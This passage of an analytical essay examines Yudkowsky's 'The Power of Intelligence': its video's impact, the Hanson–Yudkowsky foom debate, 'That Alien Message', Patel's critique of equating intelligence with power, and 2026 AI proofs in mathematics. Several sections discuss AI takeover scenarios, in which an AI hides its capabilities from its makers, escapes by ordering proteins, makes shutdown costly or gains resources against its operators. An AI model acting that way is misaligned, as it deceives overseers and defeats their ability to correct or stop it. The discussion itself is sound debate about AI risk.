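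Trazzi cited a video by the YouTuber Siliconversations that was meant to get viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI reached 1.4 million views, but people involved told Trazzi that it produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 would have been only one for every 700 views. He therefore proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what a video asks. He admitted that the larger audience might still do useful things years later, which would be hard to measure.

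*The Power of Intelligence* would score close to zero by Trazzi's standard, since its only request to viewers is to read more of Yudkowsky. But appeals tied to a particular organization carry a risk too. One LessWrong reader objected to the ControlAI appeal and spoke of betraying viewers' trust. In a reply in *All of Writer's Comments + Replies*, Writer granted that general advice on what to do would have aged better, because it would not have depended on one organization's reputation. *The Power of Intelligence* avoids this problem because it recommends only a library of essays.

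Matt Brooks, another commenter, doubted that anyone acts on a single video of any length. He thought the main benefit was that YouTube then recommends similar videos to the viewer. A reader named Lucia added that a video can attract viewers for years after its makers have paid for it, and that a snapshot of costs and views leaves these later viewers out. The channel's 11 million additional views since April 2025 fit her point, though many were for new videos and Shorts.

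Surveys could settle some of this. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which mostly works through newspapers and magazines, said his group surveys people about AI before and after they see an article or video. On average, 22 percent came to regard AI as a threat to human existence and still thought so later. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey for *The Power of Intelligence* or for Rational Animations as a whole, or a first-hand account by someone who went into AI safety because of either.

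## The argument against its critics and against events, 2008 to 2026

Hardly anyone argued with the film, but people had disputed the claim behind it since the year after the essay appeared. Robin Hanson, the economist behind the theory of grabby aliens, was one of the earliest and most persistent critics. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky, who then wrote for the same blog, argued for weeks about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave everyone else behind, which they called "foom". MIRI collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

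### Brains or culture

Hanson agrees that humans dominate the other animals, but he doesn't think the power of a single brain explains it. He began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. By 1968 Engelbart's team had a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and he understood very early that computers could help people build better computers. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so he asked why one AI should be able to do what Engelbart could not.

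Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse does not improve the brain of the person using it. He argued that an AI could rewrite the part of itself that thinks, and that people could not apply the improvement to their own brains even if the AI published it.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) retells the savanna story as an argument between a Believer and a Skeptic who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen intelligence. The Skeptic asks how brains could build anything complicated without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. He also expects chimpanzees to keep up with humans, because the two species share 95 percent of their genes and can always trade. The point about trade is presumably a dig at economists. Even the Believer is much too cautious, predicting that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts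 in only a decade.

Hanson answered that chimpanzees fell behind because genes don't cross between species. People can pick up each other's ideas through talk and imitation, so the first farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over their neighbors than humans had gained over chimpanzees. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would go to war when it could trade. Yudkowsky's point about brain rewrites explains only why *humans* could not copy the discoveries. But a world of many evenly matched AIs would be little comfort to people if none of those AIs cared about them.

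The two men debated again in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson argues in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that the key human advantage is the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made human culture more precise and portable, and free hands gave people more use for it. He adds that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it. A small difference between two kinds of ape could therefore have produced an enormous gap in power without a great difference in how their brains work. Hanson maintains this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he traces language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain.

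Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists even when surrounded by human culture. Hanson replied that most animals, however clever, refuse to take orders. This reply is weak, because it would explain why chimpanzees make poor servants better than why they fail to learn physics. But a human brought up alone in a forest would not smelt iron either. Brains and culture were both necessary, and the essay mentions only brains.

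This matters less for AI than it might seem, because a machine trained on human writing begins with most of the culture. Hanson expected superintelligences to exist one day, with abilities that came mainly from vast knowledge and computing power, but he doubted that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within weeks. The Jane Street audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson attributed the shift to the usual success of contrarians in such debates.

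A blogger at Econlib (2013) was surprised that Hanson granted that superintelligence was even plausible, since the blogger thought observation teaches more about the world than imagination does. Yudkowsky's essay answers this objection with an observer on the savanna who had eons of observations and still got humans wrong. But one reader of *Surprised by Brains* noted that a parable of this sort shows only that a radical change is possible, not how probable it is. Yudkowsky largely agreed, saying that if the analogy proved anything, the debate would have just ended, and that its main purpose was to stop people from dismissing an idea because it sounds absurd.

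### How much a trickle of data can teach

In the essay, Yudkowsky jokes about critics who think an AI needs a body, but he doesn't consider whether a mind shut in a computer could learn enough about the world to act on it. He took up that question in *That Alien Message*, a story from 22 May 2008, six months before the debate. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim in a code, which turns out to be a picture of 256 by 512 cells with 32 bits in each, or about 4.2 million bits. Further pictures follow, years apart.

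A bit answers one yes-or-no question, so each bit can at most halve the number of remaining possibilities. In principle, *n* bits can pick out one possibility from 2ⁿ, so a few million bits could distinguish between far more theories than anyone will ever think of. Human scientists come nowhere near this limit. According to a summary in the LessWrong rerun of *That Alien Message*, even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and a large team going over the message bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of gravity from one or two frames.

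The senders are slow, rather stupid beings who are running the Earth as a simulation, and the humans stand for the AI. In the film version by Frost, a million years pass on Earth while the aliens experience 167 minutes:

10⁶ years ÷ 167 minutes ≈ 3 × 10⁹

The humans therefore think about three billion times faster than the aliens who control their world. Once they reach the aliens' internet, they order proteins by email and escape without the aliens ever noticing. Yudkowsky had sketched much the same route in his 2007 talk.

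One reader of Frost's script called it a fun story and a really bad analogy. The reader objected that the humans in it have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, while an AI has only the computers that people give it. The aliens have never dealt with such a mind, whereas a real superintelligence would come after many weaker AIs, some of which would probably have caused trouble and made people wary. The reader also thought it ridiculous to infer how a creature reproduces from footage of it touching a rock. Another reader agreed that the analogy was poor, but found it a fair way to see why a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be a problem.

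The mathematics sets a ceiling on learning, but no mind is guaranteed to get near it. Physics is also the most favorable case, because its laws are simple and hold everywhere. The escape depends on predicting what the aliens will believe and do, and very different minds could evolve under the same physics. Even these humans have to wait three alien days for a laboratory to supply the proteins, which at the same rate is about 26 million years on Earth, and thinking can't shorten the wait. But in one respect the story is too pessimistic about AI, since today's models learn from a large part of everything people have written, while the humans in the story get only a trickle of data.

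### Are the most powerful people the most intelligent?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (16 May 2026) attacks the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. It begins with a conversation in which Patel gave that definition and the other person asked whether it made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel says that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He doesn't mention Yudkowsky, but one of his readers linked to "The Power of Intelligence" as the canonical example of the mistake.

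A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids the problem about Stalin but no longer connects intelligence with power. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate. Patel concludes that training AIs to be good at tasks like coding does little to make them powerful.

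Patel adds that intelligence benefits groups more than individuals. The economist Garett Jones has found that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, but that national IQ is strongly correlated with how well a country does. Smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate on projects like making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave, yet Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink the world.

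One reply was that intelligence can be a strong input to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, because charisma, ambition and a taste for risk matter too. Suppose, for illustration, that power and intelligence both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, which is high for human traits. Someone at the one-in-a-million level of power is about 4.75 standard deviations above average. Their expected intelligence is half that, about 2.4 standard deviations above average, and roughly one person in 115 is more intelligent than that. A country the size of the United States would then have about three million people cleverer than its typical ruler, even though intelligence helped a great deal in gaining power.

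Other readers used the argument about groups to support the opposite conclusion. One pointed out that a company can run thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI, and that a single system might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Another said that an AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share its memories, and that AIs can communicate with each other more easily than with humans. If groups benefit most from intelligence, well-coordinated AIs should benefit more than anyone. This assumes that the copies want the same thing, which a shared origin doesn't guarantee. Patel's automated firms are also groups of AIs, so he disagrees with these readers mainly about whether such groups would follow the ordinary rules of business.

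The essay easily answers the objection about physicists because it counts charm and strategy as intelligence. A brilliant physicist who cannot persuade anyone is less intelligent in Yudkowsky's sense than a test would suggest. He is also comparing humans with other species, and Trevithick's Britain fits that comparison well. But the same broad definition also counts Stalin as intelligent. If intelligence means whatever gets people what they want, then "intelligence brings power" is true by definition and supports no conclusion about AI.

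The claim regains some content if intelligence means the ability to find a course of action, apart from the resources a person starts with. Stalin had an army and a secret police, so a fair test of his intelligence would compare him with other people given the same resources. How much depends on ability and how much on starting position is then a factual question, and Patel has good evidence that position matters a lot among humans. Yudkowsky's own example of money supports Patel's point. Money works only among people who believe in it, so even a very clever newcomer needs other people's trust to use it.

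### What one species can predict

Humans are the only species that has taken over the planet by thinking, so the comparison with animals rests on a single case. Yudkowsky also chose that case because he knew how it ended. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, he admitted that he picks his analogies using knowledge from outside them, and that the arrival of AI won't be like the arrival of human intelligence.

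The most important difference is that people have more means of controlling AIs than animals had of controlling early humans. People design AIs, can test them before release and own the electricity supply. No animal built the first humans, read their plans or controlled their food supply. Lions could kill an individual human but could not understand that humans were becoming dangerous, or organize against them. Early humans also had many thousands of years in which nobody was trying to contain them.

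These advantages depend on people noticing a danger in time and being willing to act. In "That Alien Message", the humans' makers can switch off their universe, so the humans hide how clever they are until it is too late for the makers to stop them. If an AI could do the same, people would lose much of the benefit of watching it. An AI would also benefit if many people depended on it, because switching it off would then be expensive. The history of lions and humans cannot settle how often either of these would happen. It shows that a gap in intelligence can become a gap in power, but not how large the gap must be when the less intelligent side starts out in control.

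### The essay's list in 2026

One of the seven promises on Yudkowsky's "just sounds wrong" list has now come true. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from an obvious family, lie on a single line. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent.

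On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 modules and reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

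*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, which divides the credit between him and Claude. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to try it, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

OpenAI had solved another of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize Problems on 8 September. Its model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The prize version of the problem allows an outside force on the fluid if the force is mathematically smooth, as Quanta Magazine explains. This was only the second Millennium problem anyone had solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The controversy was about the proof's origins, because Alpöge and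 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster were working on the same problem. OpenAI denied the allegations. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote its whole result in Lean.

Forecasters predicted about as poorly as the observer on the savanna. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, though Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't keep their predictions up to date. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Claude itself put the probability for a 40-day period at 0.05 percent. Yudkowsky gave no dates in the essay, so it deserves no credit for the timing, but he was right that "it sounds absurd" is a poor guide to what a mind can do.

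The rest of the list is still undone. Nobody has visited Mars or confirmed a grand unified theory, and there is no general cure for cancer, aging or stupidity. Obesity is the closest to being solved. Drugs such as semaglutide, which came out of ordinary pharmaceutical research, produce large weight losses, but many patients regain the weight when they stop taking them.

One likely reason is that computers can check a proof within hours, while it takes years to find out whether a treatment slows aging. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in November, when he said that the methods behind the proof should work for anything "you can definitely test". The essay treats cures and theorems as products of the same trick. They may well be, but the trick works much faster when the results don't have to be tested in people.

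The jibe about robot bodies has held up better. AI agents now search the web, write and run software, and send messages without bodies. In August a team of Claude agents worked largely on its own for eleven days to produce a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic says that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote and proved the intermediate statements and checked one another's work. This also supports the readers who told Patel that AIs could work well in groups.

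### Theorems and power

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He worries that the same methods could make AI better at improving AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, takes this possibility seriously but also considers that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

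The year's results also give Hanson some support, because discoveries leaked from one group to the next, much as he said they would. Alpöge's timeline for the proof starts on 6 October with a result that OpenAI, a rival company, had announced, and ends on 16 November. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on fluids built on a program that two other mathematicians had started. But the proof came only 41 days after OpenAI's result, which is closer to the pace Yudkowsky had in mind.

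Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis on computers that people had provided. This is mildly reassuring about Claude, but it hardly tests Bostrom's scenario, which needs an AI able to seize the solar system.

The mathematical results provide little evidence about power for the same reason. Companies chose to run the models, paid for the computers and could have stopped at any time. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof so quickly because they trusted Lean and its library of definitions, so Claude didn't have to persuade anyone. Politics and business have no such checker, and an AI that wanted to get its way there would need the authority and trust that Patel describes, or a way to do without them. The essay's claim about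 power would have better support if an AI acquired money, computers or allies against its operators' wishes and kept them when they tried to take them back.
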